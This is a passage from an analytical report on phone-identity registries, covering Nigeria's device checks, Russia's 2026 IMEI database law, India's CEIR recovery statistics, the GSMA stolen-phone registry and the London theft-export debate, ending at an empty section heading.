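| IMEI checks before upload | 8.8 million | 26 October to 24 November |
| Irregularities found | 607,000 | Same |
| Fake IMEIs among them | 10,721 | Same |
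| Fake or cloned IMEIs restricted on new SIMs | 1.58 million | 1 to 24 November |
| Dealer and importer accounts opened | 874 | To date |
| Accounts with stock uploaded | 537 | To date |

About 7% of the checks raised an alarm, but only about one in a thousand found a fake IMEI. Most of the alarms were for faults in the data that a dealer could correct and resubmit, such as IMEIs in the wrong format, missing or invalid storage capacities, and a number of SIM slots that did not match the model. Counting all 607,000 alarms as fake phones would overstate the number of fakes almost 57-fold.

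If an importer uploads records for 10,000 dual-SIM phones with the storage capacity in the wrong format, the system could raise 20,000 alarms, one for each IMEI, even if none of the phones is suspect. A rise in alarms may therefore mean more counterfeits, or just more first-time dealers learning to fill in the form. Telling these apart requires counting how many flagged entries passed after correction, how many turned out to be fake, and how many the dealer never resubmitted. The last group deserves the closest attention, since a dealer with something to hide might give up. The NCC's categories also include duplicate IMEIs, which could come from a file uploaded twice or from a cloned phone.

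The checks at upload also don't show that only one phone in a thousand is fake, because they covered only stock that dealers had chosen to declare. More than a third of the accounts had declared nothing, and dealers with counterfeit stock have the least reason to upload it. Another 748 dealers were still going through onboarding and approval, according to *Nigeria: NCC's Device Checker System Goes Live, Onboards 874 Registered Dealers* (2026), a report from the newspaper This Day on allAfrica.

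In 24 days the NCC restricted 1.58 million distinct fake or cloned IMEIs on new SIMs, nearly 150 times as many fakes as it had caught at upload. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the upload checks cover stock awaiting sale and the network count covers phones already in use, many of them probably bought long before. Still, an official who relied only on dealers' uploads would have badly underestimated the problem.

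The NCC also tried to get unregistered phones registered by contacting their users, delivering 5.46 million text messages about registration and compliance over ten days. Sellers or importers then registered 75,357 phones, and the NCC confirmed 10,737 older ones and added them to the permitted list, for a total of fewer than two phones per hundred messages. Some people may have received several messages, and ten days is a short time, but users can do little if the dealer who sold them the phone does not want to appear on the register.

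### Russia's national database

The legal basis for Russia's IMEI database is Federal Law 210-FZ of 26 June 2026, a package of measures against cyberfraud. The law bars mobile operators from serving a device whose IMEI is on the prohibited list. An operator must also refuse service if it finds the same IMEI in use on someone else's device, according to Мамаев (2026), in *Путин подписал закон о создании единой базы IMEI-кодов мобильных устройств*, a report by the state broadcaster's news site.

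The government has given several reasons for the database. In December 2025 a deputy minister presented it mainly as a defence against Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks. *Russia to register all mobile phones in national database* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reported that the authorities hope to tell whether a SIM is in a phone or a drone by tying each IMEI to a telephone number, which would let them shut down the mobile internet less often. By June 2026 the digital development ministry was emphasising fraud and also wanted to stop illegal phone imports, according to *ロシア、2027年春にスマートフォン登録制度を導入* (2026), a bulletin from ニプロス, a Japanese firm of Russian translators.

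The government approved the detailed rules in Resolution 1650 on 30 November. *Цифровой паспорт для каждого телефона* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, explains how they are meant to work. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027 and cover tablets, watches, modems and routers as well as phones. Operators have until the end of that month to enter every device already registered on their networks. From 1 April they must cut off any device that is not in the database. A blocked device can still make emergency calls and reach the registration service, and the customer keeps paying the subscription while it is blocked.

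An owner can restore service by registering the phone on Gosuslugi, the government services portal. Registration is free, as the government considered a fee but dropped the idea. Each person may register two identifiers a day, which is enough for one dual-SIM phone. That limit would slow down a trader smuggling handsets in bulk, but a single account could still register 365 dual-SIM phones a year if no other limit applies. Because registration is free, Russia's scheme gives private owners much less reason to copy another phone's identifier than Pakistan's or Turkey's does.

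The final rules are stricter on timing than the draft. In October the ministry proposed giving people two weeks to register a phone brought from abroad, according to Meduza's *Russia proposes cutting off mobile service to phones brought from abroad* (2026). The resolution removed that period for customers of Russian operators, whose unregistered phones go on the prohibited list as soon as the operator reports them. Customers of foreign operators get 30 days, at most once a year for each combination of phone and subscriber.

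The database stores subscribers' identifiers as hashes, the output of a one-way function, so that officials can match records without keeping the identifiers. Antipov notes that this does not guarantee anonymity. There are so few possible subscriber numbers that someone with the database could hash them all and look for matches, unless the function also includes a secret value. The security services have wider privileges that let them register phones and SIMs that work in any combination, and conceal that they have done so.

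As of early December 2026, the database exists only as a set of rules, and the operators doubt that everything will be ready. MegaFon has said that the system needs to keep working during faults and that devices other than smartphones are difficult to register. Another operator, T2, has pointed out that some phones share an IMEI. *Антифрод 2.0*, a briefing on the June law by the law firm Пепеляев Групп, had warned that the law left the treatment of cloned and duplicated IMEIs to later rules. The resolution provides for recording duplicates, but operators still need a practical way to decide which phone to serve.

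### Phones already in use

Each government had to decide what to do about phones that people had bought before the rules existed. Blocking them would have punished millions of customers who had no way to check them, but accepting them gives some smuggled, counterfeit or altered phones the same status as legitimate ones.

| Country | Phones in use at the start | Phones that appear later |
|---|---|---|
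| Colombia | Owners could register phones with altered IMEIs during an amnesty in 2016–17 | Blocked if unregistered |
| Pakistan | Compliant phones registered automatically, others blocked in time | 60 days to register and pay duty |
| Nigeria | About 231 million devices enrolled automatically | Dealers must register stock before sale |
| Russia | Operators to enrol every device on their networks by 31 March 2027 | Blocked at once, with 30 days for foreign customers |

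Pakistan's rule, as written, was the most selective. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs told travellers that DIRBS automatically registers compliant phones on the networks and eventually blocks the rest. But the PTA's examples of non-compliant phones are stolen ones and those with duplicate or non-standard identifiers. A phone smuggled in before the launch with its factory IMEI intact would probably have counted as compliant, which in effect forgave the unpaid duty.

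Nigeria has been more generous, though its officials have not been consistent. In October an NCC director said that the commission had enrolled about 231 million devices and would not disconnect those that fell short of current standards, because their buyers had had no way to verify them. *Nigeria: NCC Registers 231 Million Devices* (2026), a Daily Trust report carried by allAfrica, quotes him as saying, "We are not blacklisting those that have come up before this." Three weeks later, a This Day article, also carried by allAfrica, reported that the NCC would block any existing device without approval. Restricting false numbers "on new SIMs" may be a compromise that lets a doubtful phone keep working until its owner changes the SIM.

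If 1% of the devices enrolled in Nigeria have a false IMEI, the permitted list began with 2.3 million false entries. The NCC can still remove an entry when it finds a clone, but it has given up the simplest test, checking whether the phone was on the list.

Russia has promised the same leniency. According to CNews' *Минцифры* (2026), the ministry responded to press reports that operators would start cutting people off in April by saying that owners of phones already in use would not need to do anything. Under the rules as Antipov describes them, a phone qualifies if an operator has registered it on its network by 31 March, even if nobody paid duty on it. The ministry announced the cut-off months ahead, so a trader with a warehouse of smuggled phones could put a working SIM into each one before that date and sell them afterwards as registered phones. An earlier, unannounced qualifying date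 would prevent this, but it would also cut off people who had bought a phone honestly in the meantime.

Most phones accepted under such amnesties will wear out within a few years, and forgers can then reuse their numbers unless the register drops them. Samaa TV reports that Pakistan has "offloaded" old IMEI records from DIRBS to make the system run more efficiently. If those numbers no longer count as registered, forgers also have fewer numbers to copy.

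## 2019 to 2026: India's Central Equipment Identity Register

India's Central Equipment Identity Register (CEIR) blocks lost and stolen phones, as registers elsewhere do, but the police also use it to find them. When someone puts a SIM into a blocked phone, the network refuses service and the police learn whose SIM it is. By October 2026 the police had recovered more than 1.4 million phones with the register's help.

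The government originally wanted the register because huge numbers of Indian phones shared an IMEI with other phones or had none, and the security services could not tell them apart.

### Thousands of phones with one number

Karmakar led a group at C-DOT, the state telecoms research centre that ran the register's first trial. In *Combating counterfeit Devices and Tampering with unique identifiers* (2018), Karmakar writes that agencies that tracked suspects and intercepted calls by IMEI kept finding several phones with the same number. Many other phones reported only zeros, or no IMEI at all. Some operators had no equipment identity register (EIR) that could block these phones, so in 2008 the government told all operators to install one.

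In October 2009, India banned imports of phones with a missing or all-zero IMEI, according to *Cloning of Mobile Number IMEI* (2012), a minister's written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. From 30 November, operators had to reject calls from such phones and from any phone whose IMEI did not match the GSMA's database.

A phone with an all-zero IMEI now needed a number that the GSMA had issued, and copying one from another phone was an easy way to get it. The minister reported no cases of more than 100 phones sharing an IMEI in 2009, 145 in 2010, 604 in 2011 and 569 in 2012. At more than 100 phones each, the 2011 cases alone imply more than 60,000 phones. The timing is consistent with the requirement leading to more copying, although officials may simply have started looking harder. The minister also said that no known technology could completely eliminate duplicates from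 a live network.

By July 2018 C-DOT had tested a central register with every operator in Maharashtra, one of the 22 service areas in India's mobile market, according to Karmakar.

| IMEIs in the Maharashtra trial | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 103,922,520 | 83.3% |
| Used with two telephone numbers | 16,981,318 | 13.6% |
| Used with more than two telephone numbers | 3,539,955 | 2.8% |
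| Invalid | 377,229 | 0.3% |
| Total | 124,821,022 | 100% |

The slides describe the 17 million as IMEIs used with more than one number, but the four rows add up exactly to the total, so the 17 million must exclude the 3.5 million used with more than two. The two groups make up 16.4% of the records. That figure overstates the cloning because, as in Colombia, many users had probably changed their SIM or passed a phone to a relative. Neither can explain the IMEI that appeared most often in the trial, 14,653 times.

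In June 2020, police in Meerut, Uttar Pradesh, found a similar case by accident. An officer's new Vivo phone kept malfunctioning after a repair, and the cyber unit noticed that its IMEI differed from the one on the box. Priezkalns reported in *Indian Police Find Same IMEI Used by 13,557 Handsets from Chinese Manufacturer* that an operator's records then showed the same IMEI on 13,557 phones in several states.

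Priezkalns blamed Vivo for ignoring the rules. The police opened a fraud case against both Vivo and its service centre, according to Udayavani's *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked* (2020). The service centre's inclusion suggests that repair staff may instead have loaded software that wrote the same number into every phone they repaired. That would explain why the number on the box was different, but they would have had to repair a lot of phones to reach 13,557.

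### From a state trial to a national register

The EIRs that operators installed after 2008 were of little use against theft because each block applied only to one operator's network in one service area. A thief could avoid a block by switching operators or taking the phone to another state. Blocking stolen phones nationwide required a central register connected to every operator.

Building the register took much longer than the government had planned. In a memo, the Department of Telecommunications (2018) set a target of finishing the Maharashtra pilot by 31 March 2018, and in July 2018 Karmakar still expected a countrywide register by March 2019. The minister launched a public pilot in Maharashtra in September 2019, according to TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Central Equipment Identity Register* (2019), a study note for civil-service exams. The service became available nationwide in May 2023 as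 part of Sanchar Saathi, a government website for reporting lost phones, fraudulent calls and unauthorised SIMs. A mobile app followed in January 2025.

The system's ability to block phones also depended on how operators' registers were connected to the central one. In the simplest arrangement, operators and the central register exchange files periodically, which is enough to spread a theft report. But to stop a second phone from connecting with a copied IMEI, an operator's EIR has to query the central register while the phone waits to connect. Karmakar said in 2018 that only a real-time connection could shut out cloned phones completely, and asked the ITU to standardise one.

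C-DOT designed the register to recognise an IMEI as altered if it is invalid, the GSMA never issued it, the GSMA issued it but no manufacturer used it, or another phone in India already has it. Identifying issued but unused numbers requires factory records, so India set out to collect them. *DoT asks handset makers to provide IMEI numbers by November 2019* reports that the Department of Telecommunications already had a record of imported phones and wanted manufacturers in India to supply the IMEIs of their phones too.

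In 2018, Karmakar expected the register to detect at least 90% of altered IMEIs. *Challenges related to unique identifier alteration, ITU-T SG11 activities, resolution through CEIR* (Karmakar, 2023) lists the same four tests but omits the estimate. A forger can pass all four by using the IMEI of a genuine phone that its owner has thrown away or taken abroad, and nobody knows how many forgers do this.

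India had to decide what to do about people whose phones already had duplicate IMEIs, as Nigeria and Russia did later when they enrolled existing phones. Its register flags new clones but lets existing phones keep working. Blocking the Meerut IMEI would have cut off more than 13,000 customers, most of whom had presumably bought their phones in good faith.

### How a lost phone comes back

To block a lost phone through the CEIR portal, the owner first files a police complaint and gets a replacement SIM for the old number, because the portal sends a one-time passcode to that number. The owner then fills in the blocking form and attaches a copy of the complaint and proof of identity. The purchase invoice is optional. The portal gives the owner a request ID, which is needed to unblock the phone later. State police can also submit the blocking request.

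Victims cannot receive the passcode until the next day, because operators have to keep text messages switched off for the first 24 hours after they activate a replacement SIM. The government's instructions tell victims to wait, according to Free Press Journal's *IMEI Tampering Can Lead To 3 Years Jail, ₹50 Lakh Fine* (2026). During this delay, a thief can still show a buyer that the phone works and sell it.

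Once the request goes through, every Indian operator blocks the phone. If somebody later puts a SIM in it, the operator finds the phone's IMEI on the blocklist and refuses service, but it also learns which SIM is in the phone. Indian operators check customers' identity documents before issuing SIMs, so the operator can link the SIM to a name. Colombia instead tried to get the name by registering the owner of every phone.

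The system then alerts the owner and the police. IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helps recover over 77,000 stolen handsets in July* (2026) says the owner's message names the police station, while the police receive details of the SIM, including alternate telephone numbers. The police can use the subscriber's identity records and the SIM's location to trace the phone, according to Sharma (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran. An officer still has to contact the subscriber and get the phone back. After collecting it, the owner uses the request ID to lift the block. The government also advises a factory reset, in case someone has installed malware.

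Like an ordinary blocklist, India's register refuses connections from blocked phones, but even one attempt to connect also produces a lead for finding the phone. The block also gives the person holding the phone a reason to hand it over, since they can't use it on an Indian network.

But the lead points to whoever inserted the SIM, who may have bought the phone from a stall without knowing it was stolen. A thief who understands the system will never put his own SIM in the phone. If someone has copied the stolen phone's IMEI, an alert may also send the police to a person who has never touched that phone, which is more serious than the loss of service caused by a false match on a blocklist. A theft report for one of the Meerut phones could have set off alerts all over India.

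In his monthly radio programme in November 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said of the service that after a report "no one will be able to use the phone", even with a new SIM, according to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helped recover over 14 lakh lost phones* (2026). This is an overstatement, because people can still get around the blocklist in the usual ways, by using the phone on Wi-Fi, exporting it or changing its IMEI, and none of these would alert the Indian police.

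### What the recovery rate measures

By June 2025 operators had blocked 3.35 million phones and the authorities had traced 2.03 million, according to The Week's *DoT's Sanchar Saathi traces over 20 lakh lost stolen phones MoS Telecom* (2025). Owners had received about 460,000, which is 23% of the traced phones but only 14% of the blocked ones. The published average recovery rate for lost phones, 22.9%, matches the share of traced phones, though most readers would take it to mean the share of reported phones that were returned.

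According to official figures, operators had blocked 3.549 million phones by August 2025. The authorities had traced 2.157 million of these and recovered 0.519 million.

traced ÷ blocked = 2.157 ÷ 3.549 = 61%

recovered ÷ traced = 0.519 ÷ 2.157 = 24%

recovered ÷ blocked = 0.519 ÷ 3.549 = 15%

All three figures are correct. The 24% is a fair measure of what the police do with the leads they receive. The 15% is the relevant figure for someone who has just lost a phone, because it also counts phones that never produced a lead.

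The totals have grown quickly since then. The December 2025 figures below come from a government factsheet, the Press Information Bureau's *Sanchar Saathi App* (2025). The October 2026 figures come from a ministry announcement published by Prokerala as *Sanchar Saathi crosses 30 crore visits* (2026). All counts are cumulative, in millions.

| Date | Blocked | Traced | Recovered | Traced ÷ blocked | Recovered ÷ traced | Recovered ÷ blocked |
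|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3.35 | 2.03 | 0.46 | 61% | 23% | 14% |
| August 2025 | 3.549 | 2.157 | 0.519 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| December 2025 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.723 | 62% | 28% | 17% |
| October 2026 | 6.096 | 3.785 | over 1.4 | 62% | 37% | 23% |

Recovered phones rose from 14% of blocked phones in June 2025 to 23% in October 2026. The rate published in June 2025 was also 23%, but it was not a share of blocked phones, so comparing it with the October 2026 rate would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

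Recoveries have also become faster, so the cumulative recovery rate is well below current performance. Between August 2025 and October 2026, operators blocked another 2.55 million phones and the police recovered at least 880,000, or about 35 for every 100 new blocks. Some of the recovered phones had been blocked before this period, so 35% is not the chance of getting a newly lost phone back.

Annual recoveries also rose. Police recovered 65,581 phones in 2023, about 230,000 in 2024 and about 470,000 in 2025. The October total implies that they recovered at least 630,000 in the first nine months of 2026. In July 2026 they recovered 77,692, three times as many as in April 2025 and the first monthly total above 75,000.

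The share of blocked phones that the authorities trace has hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement comes from police recovering a larger share of the traced phones. This supports the ministry's explanation that closer work with local police and better information for them led to more recoveries, though officers may also have been clearing a backlog of old leads.

If "traced" means that a network saw someone use the phone, as it seems to, then the steady 62% trace rate implies that most lost and stolen phones in India come back into use with their original IMEI. Either changing the IMEI is less routine than the history of reprogramming might suggest, or many people try the phone first and change the number only after the network refuses them. The other 2.3 million phones may be abroad, dismantled, working under new numbers, or unused.

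### What the figures leave out

These figures don't measure theft. The number of blocked phones rises when thieves take more phones, but also when more victims hear about the website. Recoveries help owners, but a thief who has already been paid loses nothing when the police take the phone from the buyer. Over time, buyers might become warier and pay less for phones without papers, which would make theft less profitable, but the official statistics can't be used to test this.

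Maharashtra had the service more than three years before the national launch, so researchers could have tested its effect by comparing changes in phone theft there with changes in states that did not have it yet. They would have needed theft figures that did not depend on the register, such as a survey of victims, because a new reporting service encourages people to report thefts.

The ministry's totals also combine lost and stolen phones. They do not show how long a recovery takes, how many alerts lead to the wrong person, or how many phones the police would have found anyway. It is not always clear whether they count handsets or IMEIs. The December factsheet reports 620,000 blocked IMEIs linked to fraud and, separately, 319,000 blocked devices. Dual-SIM phones would explain a ratio of almost two to one, but the factsheet does not state whether the two figures cover the same phones.

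A "recovered" phone has not necessarily been returned to its owner. Sharma reports more than 500,000 police complaints about missing phones in Delhi in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The police found 73,772 of the phones and returned 31,024. The police could not identify the owners of most of the others because the complaint had a wrong contact number or IMEI, or because the owner had since changed SIMs. On these figures, owners got back 42% of the phones that the police found and about 6% of those reported missing.

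Hindustan Times' *Delhi* (2026) gives a very different ratio. By 15 September the city's police had returned 22,882 phones, nearly 87% of those recovered, which implies a total of about 26,000. To reach 73,772 two months later, they would have had to recover more phones in those two months than in the previous eight and a half. The larger figure more likely includes phones the police had located but not collected, although that does not fit well with the explanation about missing owners.

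Delhi's complaints also suggest that many losses elsewhere go unreported. Operators blocked about 1.9 million phones nationwide between early December 2025 and early October 2026. Delhi has less than 2% of India's population, but over a similar length of time people there filed more than a quarter as many complaints as there were phones blocked nationwide. Not every complaint leads to a block, and a crowded capital probably has more theft than a village, but differences in reporting must explain much of a gap that wide.

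### Tampering, registration and resale

In 2017, India made it an offence for anyone except the manufacturer to change a phone's IMEI. Under the Telecommunications Act 2023, the penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million rupees, or both. Section 42(7) makes the offence cognisable, meaning police can arrest a suspect without a warrant, and non-bailable, meaning bail is at the court's discretion.

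The law also covers people who use, produce, trade in or possess hardware or software that they know is set up for tampering, according to Free Press Journal's report on the government's factsheet. British police struggled to prove that a stallholder intended to use his equipment unlawfully. Indian prosecutors have to prove knowledge, which may be easier, but a repairer can still say he thought the tool was for something else.

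The cyber security rules that the government issued under the Act in 2024 require manufacturers to register the IMEI of each phone made in India with the government before its first sale. Importers must do the same before bringing a phone into the country. The rules also let the government order manufacturers to help with tampered phones and IMEIs.

The government amended the rules on 22 October 2025 and republished the amendment a week later, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening the Telecom Space in India*. The new rule 8(4A) forbids manufacturers from giving a new phone an IMEI that is already in use on an Indian network, as the legal publisher Conventus Law explains. This is aimed at cases like Meerut, if the factory was to blame there. An honest manufacturer could also break the rule by accident if a forger has guessed serial numbers it has not used yet, so it now has to skip those numbers.

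The rules now also require businesses that resell or refurbish phones to check every IMEI against a central database of blocked numbers before a sale, according to Press Information Bureau's *Department of Telecommunications’ Amendment to Telecommunication Cyber Security (TCS) Rules, 2025* (2025). If dealers comply, thieves lose their easiest customers, and buyers avoid being visited by police over a stolen phone.

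The check will miss a phone whose owner has not reported it yet, and the 24-hour wait for text messages gives a thief most of a day to find a dealer. It will also miss a phone whose IMEI has been changed. A careful buyer can compare the phone with the brand and model registered to its IMEI, but a number copied from another phone of the same model would match. The duty to check applies to businesses, so a sale between strangers who met online would presumably be exempt.

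### The order to pre-install the app

On 28 November 2025 the Department of Telecommunications ordered manufacturers and importers to put the Sanchar Saathi app on every new phone for the Indian market. They had 90 days to comply and 120 to report. For phones already in warehouses and shops, they had to try to add the app through a software update. The app had to be visible when the owner first set up the phone, and manufacturers had to make sure its functions were "not disabled or restricted", according to the Ministry of Communications (2025).

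The ministry's first reason was that duplicate IMEIs made it hard to act against a suspicious phone, because the same number might be in use in several places at once. Its second was that people were buying stolen or blocked phones second-hand, which cost them money and could make them accessories to a crime. A buyer could use the app to check an IMEI before paying.

These problems are real, but the app was an indirect way to address them. Networks detect duplicate IMEIs without software on the phone, and C-DOT had designed the register so that buyers could also check an IMEI by text message or on the website. The better argument for pre-installation was that few people knew the service existed. The app had 14 million downloads in a country with more than a billion mobile subscribers.

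Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025) reported that members of the public and opposition parties objected that the order invaded privacy and made surveillance possible. The wording about disabled functions strengthened these objections because it seemed to mean that owners could not remove a government app from their phones.

Business Today's *Govt decides to remove clause making pre-installation of the app mandatory* (2025) reports that the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said critics had misconstrued that clause, 7(b). It can be read as only forbidding manufacturers to cripple the app, which would leave owners free to delete it. But the ministry's announcement had not mentioned deletion. Its factsheet of 2 December did, and called the app "fully voluntary". The factsheet also said that the app does nothing until the user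 registers, and that it collects as little personal data as it can and shares data only with law enforcement, when the law requires it.

Those assurances concerned the app, but most of the power to trace people lies in the register. Karmakar's 2018 slides list IMEI tracking and interception of calls by IMEI among the register's features. Both work through the network, so deleting the app does not affect them. The objection to the app still had some merit, because a later update can add new functions, and software on the handset can potentially reach messages and files that are not visible to the network.

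The government withdrew the order on 3 December, five days after issuing it. The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) attributes the decision to the app's "increasing acceptance" and says that 600,000 people had signed up to download it in a single day, ten times the usual rate. The ministry took this as a sign of public trust, but front-page coverage of the national row over the app is at least as good an explanation.

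By November 2026 people had downloaded the app nearly 30 million times, about twice the total when the government withdrew its order making the app compulsory. The number of phones recovered each month rose from 52,590 in November 2025 to 77,692 in July 2026. Withdrawing the order did little harm to the register because owners can also report a phone through the website, and the mobile networks trace it.

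## The shared international blocklist by 2026: missing countries and false entries

India's register can block a phone only on Indian networks. Blocking a phone that has left the country depends on the shared GSMA Device Registry. The registry has existed since 1996, but most of the world's operators still do not use it.

### Who takes part

Farrell's 2015 review of the registry's coverage relied on figures that a Canadian industry association had published in 2012. Only eight countries, including the UK, had every network taking part. In another sixteen, some networks took part, and their share of subscribers ranged from 86% in Denmark to 16% in Kenya. Canada and the United States adopted blocking in 2013, but the main destinations for trafficked phones did little or no blocking.

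Ten years after Farrell's review, the GSMA counted 130 participating operators out of about 800. Later in 2025, Jason Smith, who runs the GSMA's device services, told Mobile News in the interview *Fighting Back* that 134 operators in 44 countries were participating. The number of countries with at least one participating operator had risen from 24 to 44, but about five in six operators still did not take part.

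A count of operators could be misleading, because some have a thousand times as many customers as others. The GSMA also estimates that the registry helps protect more than a billion users. That is roughly 15% of its figure for smartphones worldwide, 6.8 billion, so the two measures give similar results.

Most participants are in the Americas and Western Europe, and the largest gaps are in Asia and Africa. Some countries outside the system run their own strict registers. Smith gave the example of Pakistan's DIRBS, which does not connect to the Device Registry. Unless Pakistan learns of foreign thefts some other way, someone could bring in a phone stolen in London, pay the duty and register it as legal.

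Joining the registry does not commit an operator to much, either. According to Mobile News, many operators do not report their customers' stolen phones, and others do not block phones that foreign operators have reported. Some download the list but leave out one country's entries, which the GSMA calls "cherry-picking". Mobile News does not name the operators or the countries. It also describes people swapping blocked phones across borders, each sending a phone that no longer works at home to someone in a country that ignores the block.

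The GSMA's theft rate is about 1% of active subscribers a year, which comes to over ten million reports among more than a billion users. The rate has held steady, but it is poor evidence on whether blocking works. It includes lost phones as well as stolen ones, and it covers only operators in the registry, so there is no outside group to compare them with. The rate could have stayed at 1% because the blocklist does nothing, or because the blocklist has offset the effect of rising phone values on theft.

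### Why operators decline

GSMA members pay nothing to connect, but an operator still has to run an equipment identity register and pay staff to take reports and handle complaints. Farrell recalls that the industry once objected to blocklists by arguing that thirty seconds of call-centre time per report would add up to millions of pounds a year. He thought this cost was small compared with the industry's total spending and the cost of the crime.

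The loss of customers is probably the bigger obstacle. In a country where dealers sell phones stolen abroad, a carrier that blocks one cuts off a paying subscriber, who may have bought it in good faith, on behalf of a victim who is another company's customer in another country.

Suppose an operator finds 50,000 phones from foreign blocklists on its network, and each brings in $4 a month. Blocking them all would put $2.4 million a year at risk. Many of those customers would try a rival's SIM in the same phone and stay with the rival if it worked. The first operator to block therefore loses business to the others, unless every operator in the country acts at once. Its own customers are no safer, because their protection depends on blocking by networks in the places where their own stolen phones end up.

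Farrell suspected that the industry also had a reason to tolerate theft at home. Manufacturers sell replacements to victims, and an operator may earn revenue from both the new phone and the stolen one. He contrasted this with how quickly the industry stopped an earlier fraud, in which criminals cloned phones to make calls at the operators' expense.

He hoped that manufacturers might press operators to block stolen phones, since stolen imports take sales from them. His example was a survey in Russia in which Motorola was the most popular make of phone, although Motorola did not sell phones there. But that meant Motorola had no sales in Russia to lose. The imports would have taken sales from its competitors, which had no stolen phones of their own to ask operators to block.

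Governments could require all their operators to block, so that none had to go first. Farrell proposed a treaty to do this, modelled on those against trafficking in drugs and endangered species. In 2025 the GSMA was still complaining that governments gave operators no encouragement. A government in an importing country has mixed motives, because its residents get cheaper phones but the treasury loses tax. The GSMA estimates that stolen phones can undercut legal ones by 10% to 30% where import duties and sales taxes are high. A finance ministry may have a better reason to act than the operators do.

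The GSMA has also looked for a way to block stolen phones without depending on reluctant operators. Many new phones have an embedded SIM, a chip that downloads a subscription from a server instead of using a removable card. Each chip has a 32-digit number, the EID. Smith told Mobile News that the GSMA planned a blocklist of EIDs, so that the servers could refuse to send a subscription to a stolen phone. The operator would not need an equipment identity register. An embedded SIM also proves its identity to the server with a private key, so changing the phone's IMEI would not get around the block.

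This would not affect a phone that also takes a removable SIM, as many still do. Smith expected the list to be running within a year. The registry's rules of April 2026 do not yet include it.

### From London to Algeria and China

British operators block stolen phones, and London's police have tried to find out where the phones go. In June 2025 the Metropolitan Police (the Met), the city's main force, gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. According to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), victims reported about 64,000 stolen smartphones in London in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024. About 80% were iPhones. Phones that cost at least £1,000 new were resold on the street for £300 to £400.

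Exported phones are hard to count because they disappear from domestic networks. In the 2000s the operator O2 gave foreign networks a copy of the British blocklist and asked them to look for calls from those phones. The phones turned up all over the world. Farrell found no other attempt to measure the trade. Around 2024 the Met used a better method, giving Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asking where they had reconnected to the internet. This method can find a phone in any country, even if it connects only over Wi-Fi.

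The Met's technology chief, Darren Scates, told the committee that about 75% of stolen phones had gone abroad, with about 28% going to Algeria and another 28% to China or Hong Kong. His colleague, Commander James Conway, said the 75% was the share of exported phones that had been reconnected and used. If both statements were right, about 56% of all stolen phones would be in use abroad. But Apple and Google could locate only phones that came online, so it is unclear how anyone could have counted the exported phones that never did. The two men were more likely giving the same figure in different words.

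A connection also doesn't prove that the phone worked. An iPhone contacts Apple's servers when someone tries to set it up, even if Activation Lock then stops them. Apple told the committee that 91% of its UK users had the lock on, so some of the 75% may have been failed attempts. Scates thought the street price suggested that buyers wanted working phones. Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) weakens that inference by saying that a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more than the whole device. Dion Price, head of the phone-locking company Trustonic, said that only 7% to 9% of stolen phones worldwide are broken up for parts, but neither he nor Apple gave data.

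The police know more about the route. Teenagers on bikes snatch the phones and wrap them in foil or signal-blocking bags to prevent tracking. A handler collects the phones, and couriers or freight companies take them out of the country. One committee member had tracked his own stolen phone from south London to Algeria within two days. *Phone giants under pressure to 'design out' thefts* (Tahir, 2025) reports that police allege a single network sent up to 40,000 phones from the UK to China in a year. Professional Security's *MPs ask for answers to mobile phone theft* reports that the Met believed one gang could have exported up to 40% of phones stolen in London. If those upper limits are close to right, a few organisations handle much of the trade.

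Scates said the registry had poor coverage in the regions around both main destinations, so a British block has little effect there. He described blocking in the UK as "not too bad", and thought this was probably why most stolen phones now went abroad.

For some models, exporting stolen phones may pay better than selling them at home ever did, despite the cost of smuggling. The GSMA says that stolen phones sell at a premium in countries where the manufacturer has no official dealers, and Bennett, in *Met chief tells tech giants to make stolen phones ‘unusable bricks’*, reports that a phone stolen in London is worth more in countries such as China.

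### Should Apple and Google refuse stolen phones?

Since October 2023 the Met has been asking Apple and Google to block stolen phones, which foreign operators will not do. Under its proposal, when a victim reported a phone stolen, the two companies would block its IMEI from their online services worldwide. Without those services a smartphone loses most of its value, whichever network it is on. The GSMA and Recipero, a company that keeps similar records, had agreed to share their data for this purpose.

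At the hearing, MPs asked repeatedly why the companies had not agreed. Gary Davis, a senior legal director at Apple, confirmed that Apple's servers already check a phone's IMEI when someone activates it, so the obstacle was not technical. He mainly worried that the request might come from "a person who claims to be the owner". He said that more than 1,000 people a month tried to impersonate Apple's customers to obtain their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. Such people could also use false theft reports against customers.

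Simon Wingrove, a software engineer at Google, said his company could already cut off a stolen phone through the owner's Google account. Operators had built the IMEI blocklist for their own use. He did not rule out using it for something else, but he thought the industry as a whole should decide whether that was safe.

Scates had put the fraud objection to Vodafone, which told the Met that it saw no significant abuse of network blocking and could reverse a mistaken block. Conway compared this to cancelling a bank card, which the bank can restore if the customer made a mistake. Some MPs suspected a commercial motive. The Met put the cost of replacing London's stolen phones at about £50 million a year, and one member suggested that Apple would lose those sales if the thefts stopped, which Davis rejected.

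A block based on the IMEI would add little for an owner whose activation lock holds. It would help the 9% or so of iPhone owners in the UK who had not turned on the lock, and owners tricked into giving thieves a password, because the phone would stay on the blocklist after the thief had removed it from the account. The trade in tricking owners this way has grown quickly, so the second group may matter more than the hearing suggested. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst who also gave evidence, thought the block would be useful as a second layer but doubted that it would greatly reduce theft.

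The harm from a false report depends on what the companies block. The Met asked them to cut reported phones off from online services, which would disable a falsely reported phone while its rightful owner was still using it. Apple's written evidence discusses a narrower measure, refusing to reactivate a phone whose IMEI is on the list. A falsely reported phone would then keep working until somebody reset it, but a thief who needs to reset a phone before selling it would be stopped at once. Apple wrote that it was now "considering how IMEI-blocking could be enacted", a change from its earlier reluctance.

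### Pressure and results in 2026

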